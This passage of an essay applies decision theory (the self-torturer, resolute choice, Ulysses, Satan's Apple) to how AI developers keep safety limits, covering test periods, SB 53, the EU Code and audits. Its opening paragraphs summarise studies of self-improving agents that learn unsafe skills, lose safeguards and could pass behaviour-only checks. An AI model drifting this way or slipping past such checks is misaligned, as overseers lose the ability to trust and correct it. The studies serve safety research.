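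Some of the harm starts with bad instructions from outside. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones and let agents save what they learned as reusable skills. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of them the harm reappeared in a new session with only ordinary tasks. Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut average harm in the new session from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate comparison, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed in the new session from 53% to 41%. A gentler version of the checks cut harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52%.

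A better acceptance test can help when the danger is visible in the agent's behaviour. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two updates can earn the same score although only one is safe. Before keeping an update, the system looks for another with the same score but different behaviour, runs both and asks a model which is less safe. In tests with ten rounds of updates to small programs in simple grid worlds, this reduced the share of runs in which safety worsened at any point from 30.4% to 0.4%. A masked deletion would be harder to catch this way, because the agent may behave just as safely afterwards.

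Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no group of AI agents can keep improving itself in complete isolation and stay safe. They argue that a system cut off from outside correction can't gain information about human safety standards. This follows from a standard theorem, but the theorem allows the amount of information to stay constant. To show that safety declines, they need further assumptions, chiefly that safe behaviour becomes rarer once it stops appearing in the agents' training data.

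Wang and colleagues also ran two self-improving systems built on a small model, Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one, the average harmfulness of answers to hostile requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less truthful. Neither received outside correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. They suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and restoring the last safe version if the agents have changed too much. That would limit gradual changes in behaviour, but a system that had lost its redundant safeguards could still pass a check that only tested behaviour.

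*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes agents that became less safe as they changed their own models, memories, tools or workflows. In one system that operates a computer through its screen, the rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey still leaves open whether a loop with no human input can preserve a safety property from one round to the next.

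## Resolute choice, or keeping to a plan

Once So and colleagues froze an agent's safety text, its safeguards were no longer open to reconsideration, whatever the later test scores. The self-torturer has no such protection. He can decide in the first week where he will stop, but he will be free to reconsider when he gets there, and he already knows that he will prefer to go on. Defenders of resolute choice hold that his early decision can still settle whether he stops.

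### Choosing a stopping point in advance

In Quinn's solution, the self-torturer surveys the whole series before he accepts any money. During the first trial period, he compares settings far enough apart to feel different, such as every fiftieth one, and considers the money he would have at each. Suppose he prefers stopping at 100, with $1 million, to stopping at 0 or 50, and prefers stopping at 50 to stopping at 150. He plans to stop at 100 and gets there in a little under two years.

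At setting 100, the self-torturer gets the usual offer and would prefer to go on to 101. But he knew in the first week that he would face this choice, and even then he preferred 101 to 100. White quotes Quinn's principle that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all later facts, including facts about preferences. The self-torturer has learned nothing new, so he should stay at 100.

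He would be free to make a new plan if the facts turned out to be different from what he expected, for instance if a doctor found in week 60 that the current was damaging his nerves. But the principle doesn't explain why someone should keep to a past decision when he can ignore it and wants to.

### What keeping the plan earns

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) traces the problem to an assumption he calls separability. It requires a person at any point in a series to choose as he would if he faced the remaining options with no history behind them. A self-torturer who accepts separability chooses at setting 100 as if he had started there. He takes the $10,000, and at 101 he does the same. If he is also sophisticated, meaning that he foresees these later choices, he never leaves 0.

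A resolute self-torturer ends up with $1 million and a bearable current, while a sophisticated one gets nothing, although he too prefers 100 to 0 in every week. McClennen argues that the sophisticated chooser misses the better result only because he habitually reopens decisions, so he has a reason to stop doing that. Decision theorists already reject myopia because sophisticated choosers do better, and McClennen thinks they should accept the same argument for resolute choice, since resolute choosers do better still. He would therefore tell the self-torturer to stay at 100, as long as events have gone as expected. He makes an exception for people who have reason to doubt their capacity for rational choice.

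This argument supports having a plan more than it supports any particular plan. McClennen wants choosers to reject a plan if they would prefer some other plan at every time. Ulysses' plan to sail past the Sirens passes this test, because he would prefer another plan only while he hears them. None of the self-torturer's plans can pass, because his preferences are cyclic and for any stopping point there is another that he prefers every week. He has to choose his stopping point some other way, such as by comparing every fiftieth setting.

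The philosopher David Gauthier also defends resoluteness by its results. On his view, as Thoma (2018) explains it in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality*, someone deciding whether to act on an earlier resolution should compare how well he will do if he acts on it with how well he would have done if he had never made it. Without a plan, a sophisticated self-torturer would have stayed at 0. Stopping at 100 as planned is better than that, so he should stop, and he need not ask whether 101 would be better still.

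Gauthier's view also releases people from some plans. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Suppose a self-torturer planned to stop at 600 but realised at 400 that he would rather have stayed at 0 than live at 600. He could stop early. But whether a plan binds him depends heavily on what he would have done without it. If he would have drifted to 1,000, stopping at 900 is an improvement, and Gauthier's two questions would support a plan to stop there.

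### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, considers a more ordinary case, a woman whose policy is to drink one glass of wine at dinner because a second spoils her evening's work. During dinner, she ranks two glasses above one, just this once. Bratman thinks that such a ranking would normally override an old policy. But she knows that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she doesn't. People who make plans care how they will see things later, so this knowledge can take away her current ranking's authority to override the policy.

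The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this no-regret condition to the self-torturer. If he changes his plan at 100 simply because he prefers the next setting, he will have the same reason to change it at 101 and every setting after that, and he will end up at a setting he regrets. Bratman therefore also advises him to stay at 100, though he allows that regret is sometimes misguided.

His argument depends on a forecast of what the self-torturer will do after breaking his plan. If he took one more step and then stopped for good, he would be $10,000 richer, feel no different and regret nothing. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind and stops at 26, and they ask what she has done wrong. White calls this a good question but thinks it shows only what a defender of plans has to explain. Bratman could answer that she took a foolish risk. Suppose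 the self-torturer would give up $5 million to be at 100 rather than 1,000. By expected value, he should then refuse the extra $10,000 if breaking his plan once has more than a one-in-500 chance of leading him all the way to 1,000. Someone with a long record of stopping when he means to might reasonably estimate a lower chance.

Because of the no-regret condition, Bratman disagrees with Gauthier and McClennen about the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Gauthier and McClennen say that you should form the intention and then drink, because people who reason this way get the million. Bratman says that you should not drink, because you would later regret making yourself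 ill for nothing.

A company is in a similar position if it wins public trust when it announces a safety limit and bears the burden of keeping it in the years that follow. On Gauthier's view, the company should keep the limit as long as it remains better off than if it had never announced one. On Bratman's view, it also matters whether the limit does any good, because managers might come to regret breaking a useful limit but would have little reason to regret dropping one that served only to impress.

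### Changing the preference to fit the plan

All these arguments require the self-torturer to act against what he prefers at the time. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, tries to avoid this. Many people want to govern their own lives over time, which involves carrying out their plans. Someone with this aim has a further reason to keep a resolution, and taking that reason into account may shift her evaluation back in favour of the plan. The self-torturer at setting 100 might find that he no longer prefers 101, because moving there would mean letting each week's offer determine how he lives.

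Bratman says this will happen sometimes but not always, because other aims can outweigh self-government. This limits how useful the idea is in a long series. If self-government is worth less than $10,000 to the self-torturer at setting 100, it will probably be worth less than that at 101 and 102. Similarly, an organisation's managers would be no safer if they valued keeping their plans but valued each quarter's revenue more.

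### Three doubts about keeping to a plan

Critics of rules have long complained of "rule worship", the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's term for following a rule when breaking it would do more good. The complaint also applies to plans. Being someone who keeps his plans may be good even if keeping this one is not, and at setting 100 the money is already in the bank. Bratman takes the danger seriously and calls it "policy worship". He answers that anyone who wants to depart from a plan bears the burden of proof, but that a present preference normally meets it, except in special cases, such as when the person can foresee regret.

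Thoma takes the complaint further with the example of someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break but, after the first, prefers to watch another. Gauthier would tell her to deliberate in whichever way best serves her preferences. But the way that best serves the preferences she has after the first episode would let her watch the second. Even if she still wants to stop after one episode tomorrow and every day after that, a policy of always resisting temptation except today would serve her present preferences best. Thoma points out that nothing in the idea of serving one's preferences requires her to treat similar days alike.

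This objection is worse for the self-torturer, even though his preferences never change. The television viewer preferred one episode when she made her plan, but the self-torturer preferred setting 101 to setting 100 from the beginning. A policy of keeping all his plans except for taking one extra step at 100 would therefore have suited him better in the first week too.

Thoma concludes that these defences fail as long as a person's preferences between outcomes are the final standard. If they are not, the preference for a second episode may misrepresent what the viewer really wants, and she should ignore it whether or not she made a plan. Thoma thinks a plan could still help in one special case, where several rankings would express someone's underlying desires equally well. The self-torturer may be such a case. His wishes for comfort and money might fit a ranking with setting 100 at the top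 as well as one with 110 at the top, while no acceptable ranking puts 1,000 above 0. By adopting one of these rankings and keeping to it, he avoids a result that is bad on all of them.

This also helps with the worry that the stopping point is arbitrary. A self-torturer who plans to stop at 100 could as easily have chosen 99 or 101, so one more step seems harmless. People often have to make such choices without a decisive reason, and they do worse if they keep changing their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham, who cannot tell whether he should obey God or save his son. Either choice would be reasonable, but if he sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has destroyed his son's trust for nothing. The self-torturer loses nothing comparable by moving to 101. His reason to stop at 100 is that he has to stop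 somewhere, and the argument that one more step makes no difference would apply equally at 101.

He might instead replace his plan at 100 with a new, seemingly careful plan to stop at 110. If the latest plan always has authority, resoluteness does not protect him. Quinn's principle blocks the replacement because the first plan still binds him and he has no new fact that would justify setting it aside. White reaches a similar result for plans that a person could reasonably have made. When such plans have different starting dates and conflict, he gives priority to the ones covering the longest period, so what was reasonable at 0 overrides what looks reasonable at 100.

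### Plans that outlive the people who made them

In the test-period example, the resolute company decided to stop cutting at 45 days. Suppose the managers who made that decision have all left by the time the test period is down to 45 days. Their successors prefer 44 days and never promised anyone they would stop at 45.

Thoma raises the same difficulty about a single person. McClennen's argument treats a person's earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating, but the later self had no say in the arrangement. Thoma compares the later self to a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half his field in the hope of help in return. The farmer never agreed to this, and if he cares only about his own harvest, he has no reason to return the favour. Bratman adds that if the later self breaks the bargain, the earlier self cannot respond, because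 it no longer exists.

Companies are better placed than individuals to keep to a plan, because old and new managers overlap. A board can require a new manager to accept the 45-day limit as a condition of the job, and the board will still be there if she breaks her word. She can also read the reasons for the limit and object to them before she accepts.

In 2005, Bratman left open whether his arguments apply to groups and institutions. His later paper mentions the builders of a cathedral, who work on a shared project across generations. On this model, a company is resolute if each new group of managers treats the limit as part of work already under way, as masons build on walls that others began. But the masons all want a finished cathedral, while a new chief executive may have been hired to pursue a different goal.

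McClennen cites the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who argued in 1977 that governments should follow binding rules in long-range policy rather than decide case by case. He argues that if a society gains by binding its officials to a policy, it gains more when they follow the policy voluntarily, because it saves the cost of enforcement. He expects people to begin with enforcement and gradually need less of it as they come to see the benefits of rules.

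NASA's record after the Challenger accident suggests the opposite, since many of its reforms lapsed as safe flights accumulated. McClennen's argument depends on everyone being able to see when someone breaks a rule, but outsiders can tell that a test took 44 days only if the company publishes the dates.

### Bright lines and the burden of proof

McClennen borrows from the philosopher John Rawls a distinction between two kinds of rule. A maxim sums up past experience, and anyone may depart from it when the reasons behind it favor doing something else. If "Test for about 45 days" is a maxim, a manager who thinks 44 will do as well can choose 44. Under a practice rule, she could not make that decision. In baseball, for example, a batter who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth by arguing that it would make the game more enjoyable. He can campaign to change the rules, but only through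 the procedure for changing them, not while he is at bat.

A practice rule protects best against small steps if it is also a bright-line rule, meaning one whose breach anyone can recognise without judgement. "No release before 45 full days of testing" is a bright-line rule, and a cut from 45 days to 44 breaches it as plainly as a cut to ten. If the rule were instead "No release without adequate testing", the company could cut the days one at a time without ever clearly breaking it, because nobody can say which lost day makes the testing inadequate.

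The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. It forbids a 44-day test that would have been good enough and permits a 45-day test of a much more dangerous model that needed 90. Managers can also follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Twenty testers working for 45 days give a model 900 tester-days, but the company could dismiss half of them and give it only 450 without breaking the rule. Something similar happened in a study by So and colleagues, where an agent's login rules stayed unchanged while new text elsewhere undermined them. A company worried about staff cuts could set the minimum in tester-days.

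Any such rule needs a way to make exceptions, and much depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the 45th day of testing catches a serious fault in one release in fifty. There is an 82% chance that it will catch none in ten releases, so if the testers have to prove from ten releases that the day matters, they will usually fail. If the manager instead has to show with 95% confidence that it catches a serious fault in fewer than one release in a hundred, she will need about 300 releases in which it caught none. With only ten releases, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose.

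The company should therefore fix the burden of proof when it sets the rule, and write down who must prove what, to whom and to what standard. Otherwise the burden can shift under pressure, as it did on the night before Challenger's launch. A fixed burden will also block some harmless cuts for lack of evidence, though a trial with planted faults could supply that evidence sooner than 300 releases would.

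### The foreseen-facts test

Quinn's principle, McClennen's exception for new information and White's condition that nothing has changed unforeseeably all suggest the same way of telling a legitimate revision from erosion. When someone proposes to loosen a limit, the people responsible for it can ask three questions:

1. On what fact does the proposal rest?
2. Did those who set the limit foresee this fact, or should they have?
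3. If not, would knowing it have led them to set a different limit?

If the people who set the limit foresaw the fact, or should have, the limit stands, because they set it with that temptation in mind. If they could not have foreseen it and it would have changed their decision, the company should revise the limit. It should then repeat the original comparison with 60 days, since comparing only with 45 would again let it accept compromises one step at a time.

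| Reason for testing less than 45 days | Could the managers have foreseen it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One day makes no noticeable difference | Yes, it was true of every earlier cut | Keep the limit |
| The last ten releases caused no harm | Yes, they expected this when they chose 45 days | Keep the limit |
| A competitor tests for only 30 days | Yes, they knew they had competitors | Keep the limit |
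| A new tool finds in one day the planted faults that used to take a week | No | Set a new limit, starting from 60 days |
| The office has moved and the testers have new desks | No, but it would not have changed their decision | Keep the limit |

The temptations are all to test less, so the company needs to ask these questions only about proposals to loosen the limit. Anyone who learns of a new danger should be able to lengthen a test without first proving that nobody could have foreseen it.

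The second question is the easiest to abuse. Three years later, managers who want a shorter test will underestimate how much their predecessors foresaw. The people who set the limit can guard against this by listing the arguments they expect against it and the kinds of evidence that should change it. AI companies that have rewritten their pledges to pause development would be easier to judge if they had published such lists with the original pledges.

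People may also foresee a fact without foreseeing how much it will matter. Thoma mentions Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. She knew that labour would hurt, but her request may reflect what she cares about better than her earlier decision did, and few people would tell her to keep to the plan. Similarly, the managers may have expected competition, but not a competitor so successful that it could put them out of business. They can reduce the problem by setting thresholds in advance, for example that a loss of sales below 30% does not count as a new fact.

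The three questions also cannot justify keeping a plan that was bad from the start, because Quinn's principle covers only reasonable plans. If the managers chose 45 days because of an arithmetical error, their successors should correct it, even though circumstances have not changed. To keep this from becoming another excuse, the company could require them to demonstrate the error to someone who gains nothing from an earlier release. A chief executive who controls that person's job can still get the answer she wants, unless the company has taken the decision out of her control.

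## Binding precommitment, or removing the later choice

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs to be freed, but the crew rows on. The social theorist Jon Elster made the story the standard example of binding precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

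Binding precommitment prevents or penalizes a later departure from the plan. Unlike a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan he could abandon, Ulysses is tied to the mast and needs no willpower to keep to his. He does need foresight and a crew who will follow his earlier order even when he tells them to untie him. The wax in the crew's ears matters as much as the rope, because they would probably have untied him if they had heard the song.

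In the test-period example, the sophisticated company stayed at 60 days because it couldn't count on itself to stop at 45. If it could make a 44-day test impossible from the outset, it could safely cut to 45 days and get the gains from all fifteen one-day cuts. Likewise, the self-torturer could have an engineer disable every setting above 100.

People usually bind themselves because they expect their judgement to be distorted, as Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to distort his. The self-torturer and the company expect no change in what they want. But Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that even someone with constant values and faultless reasoning may need to be able to bind herself.

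### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbers them. Eve may eat whichever pieces she likes. If she eats a finite number, she suffers no penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 keeps the total finite, so she stays in the Garden and has more to eat. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave with or without piece 1, so she might as well have it. Either way, she does better to take piece 1. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

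Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the story numbers. The pieces are half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. Satan offers the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its share of the apple, and expulsion costs 10. If Eve takes the first n pieces and no more, she ends up with

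1 − (1/2)^n.

Ten pieces are worth 0.999, so she could have almost the whole apple and keep the Garden. If she takes every piece, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

Unlike the self-torturer, Eve has no cyclic preferences, because a single score ranks all her options. She also has no tipping point to find, since no single piece gets her expelled.

### Choosing all at once, or one piece at a time

What Eve should do depends on details that Satan leaves out. Suppose she must choose all her pieces in one decision. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this with choosing an outfit. If your green trousers look better than your other trousers whatever else you wear, the best outfit includes them. That inference relies on there being finitely many outfits, so that one is best or ties for best. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. So it doesn't follow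 that she should take every piece, even though each is worth taking whatever else she takes. She should take some large finite number, but no particular number is the right one.

If Satan offers the pieces one by one and Eve can bind herself, she is in much the same position. She can commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, which leaves her no more decisions to make.

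If she can't bind herself, she has to consider how taking one piece will affect her later choices. She should refuse piece 1 if taking it would lead her to take all the rest and refusing it would lead her to refuse them. But if she is certain that her present choice never influences a later one, she can treat her later choices as fixed, and Satan's argument is correct for every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled. In their view, an ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will still be free to take the next one and will have good reason to. Defenders of resolute choice would disagree.

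Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer's choices are irrational as a series even though each one is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this is possible. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, and that a standard that applied only to the whole series could not move anyone to choose differently. Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that the self-torturer's project of living without much pain gives him a reason to refuse some of the offers.

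This excuse covers fewer people than it might seem to. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the result, so he doesn't care which he gives, and he happens to say "0" every time. They say that if Fred could have made "1" more likely by forming an intention at the start, he was irrational not to do so. A company can nearly always do something now to affect its later decisions, so its managers can rarely claim Eve's excuse.

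### Separate advisers

Arntzenius and colleagues make their conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, cares only about Eve's interests, and decides about one piece at the same time as the others decide about theirs. Adviser 37 knows that he can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others should do the same with their pieces, and Eve is expelled even though all her advisers are loyal and rational.

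Adviser 37 might reason that the others are like him, so if he refuses, they probably will too. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, would count this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists, who count only what an act causes, and they reject this reason.

Many institutions divide responsibility in a similar way. One manager decides how long to test a model, another how many testers to employ, and a third how much of the model's activity to log. Each may be right that her own cut benefits the company, given what the others are doing. Replacing them with more conscientious managers wouldn't help, but the company could put one person in charge of all the cuts. Because the number of managers is finite, one manager's cut can be the one that makes the combined result catastrophic, so the managers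 have more reason than the advisers to hold back.

### Whether inability to bind is an excuse

Meacham thinks Arntzenius and colleagues are too lenient toward standard decision theory. He attributes to them what he calls the Binding Principle, and reports that they confirmed the attribution. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves.

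One of his objections concerns Newcomb's problem, over which causal and evidential decision theorists have long disagreed. You may take either a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is inside. Evidential theorists take only the closed box and usually end up far richer, which they cite in their favour.

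Causal theorists can answer with a case in which evidential theorists end up poorer, and Arntzenius himself devised one. You bet on ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. The evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, since she would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose nine bets and finish $7 down. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up.

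The Binding Principle removes this answer. An evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions, so her losses would no longer count against her theory. Binding wouldn't help the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had filled the box before he was born. So the principle protects causal decision theory from Satan's Apple but weakens it in its dispute with evidential decision theory, which its defenders care about more.

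Meacham also attacks the principle directly. He argues that if Eve would be fine when able to bind herself, that only shows she would be fine in a different situation. She would also do better if she knew everything, but nobody accepts that as an excuse for a theory that gives bad advice to ignorant people. The excuse would work if no theory could help people who can't bind themselves, but Meacham offers one that can, called cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, people should do what they would have wanted, at the start, to bind themselves to do, so Eve is permitted to stop after finitely many pieces. Like White's proposal for the self-torturer, it applies even to someone who never made a plan.

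Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, also doubt that binding solves the problem. They trace the problem to a "discontinuity at infinity". Eve's score climbs towards 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking all of them scores far below 1. They point out that a clever trader could exploit Eve with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. Philosophers often use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. They conclude that if neither binding nor any other proposal explains what Eve did wrong, those arguments are invalid. The self-torturer's ruin would then not be enough to show that his preferences are irrational.

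This dispute is about whether to blame the theory. Meacham agrees that the ability to bind oneself is desirable, and a company whose managers don't follow cohesive decision theory would still benefit from having it.

### How strong the binding has to be

Eve's binding would have to be almost perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with noticing that it fails if she has an independent chance of lapsing at each later choice, however small. Even if her chance of taking each forbidden piece were one in ten million, she would take infinitely many of them with probability 1.

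Small chances of breaking a rule add up even over a finite number of decisions. Suppose a company has a rule against releasing a model before 45 full days of testing, and each release carries an independent 2% chance that someone grants a waiver. The chance that no one waives the rule in 100 releases is 0.98^100, or about 13%. By the 35th release, someone has more likely than not waived it. To have a 95% chance of no waivers in 100 releases, the company would need to keep the chance of a waiver to about one in 2,000 or less per release.

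On average, the company would grant two waivers in 100 releases, which may be tolerable if each covers only one release. But waivers can set precedents, and NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row. If the first waiver raised the chance of each later one from 2% to 20%, the company would grant about twelve on average.

Requiring a second approval helps a great deal if the second approver decides independently and isn't under the same commercial pressure as the first. If each would grant a waiver 2% of the time, both would do so only 0.04% of the time, and the chance of getting through 100 releases without a waiver would be 96%. If the second approver felt the same pressure and agreed to half of the waivers that the first one granted, that chance would be only 37%.

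### Who can untie a developer

A statute, an outside body with a veto, or the threat of liability can bind an AI developer. An independent audit can too, but more weakly. Each of these constraints lasts only as long as the people who can undo it choose to keep it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The legislature could repeal it, but new California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and a faster bill generally needs a two-thirds vote, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Congress could override SB 53 with a federal law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so the two could set part of it aside by signing a conflicting contract.

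Companies can also lobby to weaken a law before it takes effect. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. But New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A developer that escaped California's law might still have to follow theirs, unless Congress overrode all three.

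An outside body with a veto is the closest equivalent to Ulysses' crew. California has no such body for AI, and Moses notes that no law sets a standard models must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown. The state released next steps in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and could withdraw the order.

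If a company's board creates the body that holds the veto, the board may be able to abolish it at a single meeting. Whoever appoints the body's members can also replace them with more agreeable ones. A veto can weaken even if no one abolishes it, as when the Federal Aviation Administration left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees.

Liability leaves the developer free to depart from its plan but makes it pay for any harm that results. Under the usual negligence standard, a company that cut its test to ten days could argue that it had acted with reasonable care, and its competitors' equally short tests might help its case. Strict liability would make it pay even if each cut had looked reasonable. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible if it hurts anyone, whatever precautions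 the owner took. He warns that strict liability for AI might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Strict liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a shortcut earns $200 million and carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the shortcut isn't worth taking. But a company with assets of $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million and it would gain by taking the shortcut.

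An audit binds a developer only if someone acts on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance and recommends the second for the leading companies in the near term. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper calls for rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes its systems.

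Moses summarises two laws that California has passed on AI auditors. One creates a class of auditors with state credentials, and a court may treat their audits as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues the developer. The other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

| Means | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| State statute | The legislature, Congress or, under SB 53, a federal body that signs a conflicting contract with the developer | Usually months for a new law, but only as long as it takes to sign a contract |
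| Outside body with a veto | Whoever wrote its charter or appoints its members, or the body itself by granting waivers | Possibly one meeting if the company created it, and longer if a statute did |
| Liability | The legislature or the courts, or an official who alone has the power to sue | Months or years to change the law, but at once if the official declines to sue |
| Independent audit | The developer, if the audit is voluntary | When the auditor's contract ends |

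### Rewriting a safety framework

California and the European Union both have rules for what a developer must do when it changes its framework. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers companies that choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives a timetable under which the European Commission's AI Office could enforce the underlying rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing ones from August 2027.

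| When a developer changes its framework | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive it | The public, though the developer may redact trade secrets and some other details | The AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material modification | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Explanation | A published justification | A changelog describing how and why the framework changed |
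| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |
| Approval in advance | None | None |

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. If the company in the test-period example had published a 45-day minimum and then released a model after 44 days, only California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company just large enough for the law to apply. The company could avoid the penalty by changing the minimum to 44 days before the release. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

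The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". A company that shortened its test one day at a time might argue that no single change was material, so it owed the public no justification. If it did publish a justification, it would have to cover only the latest change. The EU's changelog likewise describes each update separately. To catch gradual weakening, regulators could require companies to compare every new version with the first one they published.

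The EU Code goes further than SB 53 in two respects. Under the Code, a company must regularly assess whether its whole framework suits the risks of its models, including those it expects over the next 12 months. An honest assessment could show that the company's test had become too short, even if every cut had looked harmless. The Code also requires each framework to be at least state of the art. That would stop a company from falling far behind its competitors' best practice, but it might not stop the whole industry from relaxing its standards together.

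### The cost of a wrong rule

A binding rule can prevent a company from correcting a mistake. If a statute had required NASA to run its leak checks at the higher pressure, for example, engineers who found that this pressure led to O-ring damage would have needed a new law before they could lower it.

SB 53 defines the models it covers as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update this definition, but only the legislature can change it.

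The people who choose a rule may also not be the ones bound by it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt the comparison between Ulysses and constitution-makers, because constitutions often bind other people. A board that sets an unbreakable limit mostly binds later managers, who may know more about the risks.

Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that, without a binding rule, drift will lead to a disaster costing $10 billion, and a 20% chance that the rule will prove wrong and cost it $500 million in useless delay. An unbreakable rule prevents an expected loss of $200 million and has an expected cost of $100 million, so its net value is $100 million. A slow procedure for revising the rule would reduce the cost of a mistake to $100 million but leave a quarter of the risk from drift in place. The revisable rule therefore prevents $150 million in expected losses at an expected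 cost of $20 million, and its net value of $130 million makes it the better choice. If the disaster would cost $20 billion, however, the unbreakable rule is better, with a net value of $300 million compared with $280 million for the revisable one.

A company can reduce the harm from a mistake in the rule by barring itself only from loosening it. It can also commit to a result and leave the method open. For example, a rule that testers must catch a set percentage of planted faults would let the company replace a slower tool with a better one, though someone would have to keep the planted faults up to date.

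A compulsory delay is a milder form of binding. Three and a half days before the early release date, the manager with present bias stopped wanting to run the final safety check. If she had to request any waiver ten days in advance, she would still want to run the check on the last day she could ask, so she would not ask. The same delay would do little for the self-torturer. His preferences never change, so he would apply for each advance ten days early.

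## What became of AI companies' commitments to pause

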